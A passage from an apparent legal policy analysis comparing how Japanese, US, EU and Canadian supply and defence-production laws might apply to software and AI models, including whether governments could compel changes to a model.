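The amendment extends support to services that are essential to supplying a critical product, such as laying undersea cables or launching satellites. Companies must use the service essentially for that purpose, so draft government guidelines exclude ordinary freight, which carries all sorts of goods. A general-purpose data center would probably fail the same test. That would hardly matter for AI, because METI already subsidizes computers as part of the means of producing cloud programs. Japan named software four years before it added services, whereas the DPA has covered services since 1992 and still does not mention software.

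Ministers can also ask for cooperation when supply is at risk. The draft guidelines' example is asking a company to postpone or abandon its takeover of a business with an approved plan. If a foreign buyer bid for Sakura, the minister might ask it to wait. The experts the government consulted warned that such requests should not burden companies excessively, which suggests that they expected companies to find them hard to ignore. Baker made a similar point about informal pressure under the DPA. But an American official can threaten a company with a compulsory order, and this part of the Japanese law does not provide for such orders.

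The draft guidelines would also let ministries support products for government customers, including the armed forces and police. Japan could then subsidize AI computing intended partly for military use, much as the United States can under Title III.

### The European Union and Canada

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), known as IMERA, has applied since 29 May 2026. It lets the European Commission intervene when a crisis disrupts trade within the EU. According to a Taiwanese government briefing, *歐盟「內部市場市場緊急與韌性法IMERA」簡介* (2024), the Council, which represents the national governments, must first activate the emergency mode, for up to six months at a time, and adopt a list of crisis-relevant goods and services.

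The Commission can then ask companies about their production capacity, stocks and supply problems. According to Global Trade Review's *EU agrees supply chain crisis measures to prevent goods shortages*, a company that refuses has to explain why. The Commission can also ask a company to prioritize producing or supplying goods that are in persistent shortage, which EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures* calls a "priority-rated request".

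The EU request does not bind a company that turns it down, although its name resembles that of a rated order. Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists an article on fines for failing to comply with an "expressly accepted" request. The Commission can fine a company that accepted a request only if it failed to comply deliberately or through gross negligence.

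If an outage at a large cloud provider threatened hospitals across Europe, the Council could list hosted software as a crisis-relevant service, and the Commission could ask other providers how much spare capacity they had. It probably could not send them a priority request, because those cover only goods. A downloadable program might count as a good, but its developer could still decline a request if it disliked the terms.

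Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can require certain chip factories to put orders for crisis-relevant products ahead of their other work during a semiconductor crisis. The duty falls mainly on companies that applied for a special status with advantages such as faster permits, or that accepted the duty in return for public money. A company can ask the Commission to review an order that it lacks the capability or capacity to fill. The act could help a European AI company get chips for its servers, but it gives the Commission no power over the models that run on them.

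Canada's Defence Production Act has a similar name to the American act but is mainly a purchasing law. It authorizes a minister to buy "defence supplies", which include arms, ships, vehicles and other "articles, materials, substances and things". A copy of a program might count as a thing, and the minister can also arrange for commercial services, so the government can buy hosted AI. However, this purchasing power does not oblige anyone to sell. The Emergencies Act of 1988 does allow compulsion, by letting the cabinet take control of property and services in an international emergency, but it does not name software either.

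### Writing a supply law for software

Japan's parliament named software explicitly in a law under which the government pays companies that volunteer. The House bill to rewrite the DPA is similar in that its only rule specifically about software sets out what kind agencies should buy. The laws that let a government dictate the kind and quality of a product are much older, and their drafters had arms factories, mines and steel in mind.

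Japan's mild approach to cloud programs probably reflects its general approach to business more than any judgment about software, since it also relies on subsidies for fertilizer and batteries. Its drafters were worried about losing access to foreign services and may never have considered a domestic developer that refused to remove a safety feature. A law may also omit software without its drafters intending to exclude it. But legislators can name software when they want to settle whether a law covers it. EU legislators did so in October 2024, the month they adopted IMERA, in a product liability directive that expressly counts software as a product.

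Naming software in the law would settle only the first of the three questions. A legislature that wanted to compel the supply of AI would also have to decide whether the government is entitled to answers from a hosted model or to a copy of the weights. Title 10 gives officials control over a product's "kind, quantity, or quality" in just a few words, but that wording relies on an inspector being able to look at a finished shell and tell whether it meets the order. For a retrained model, the law would need to specify who chooses the tests and who is responsible for behavior the tests miss. Japan has not had to write such rules because a developer there can turn down the subsidy and leave its model unchanged.
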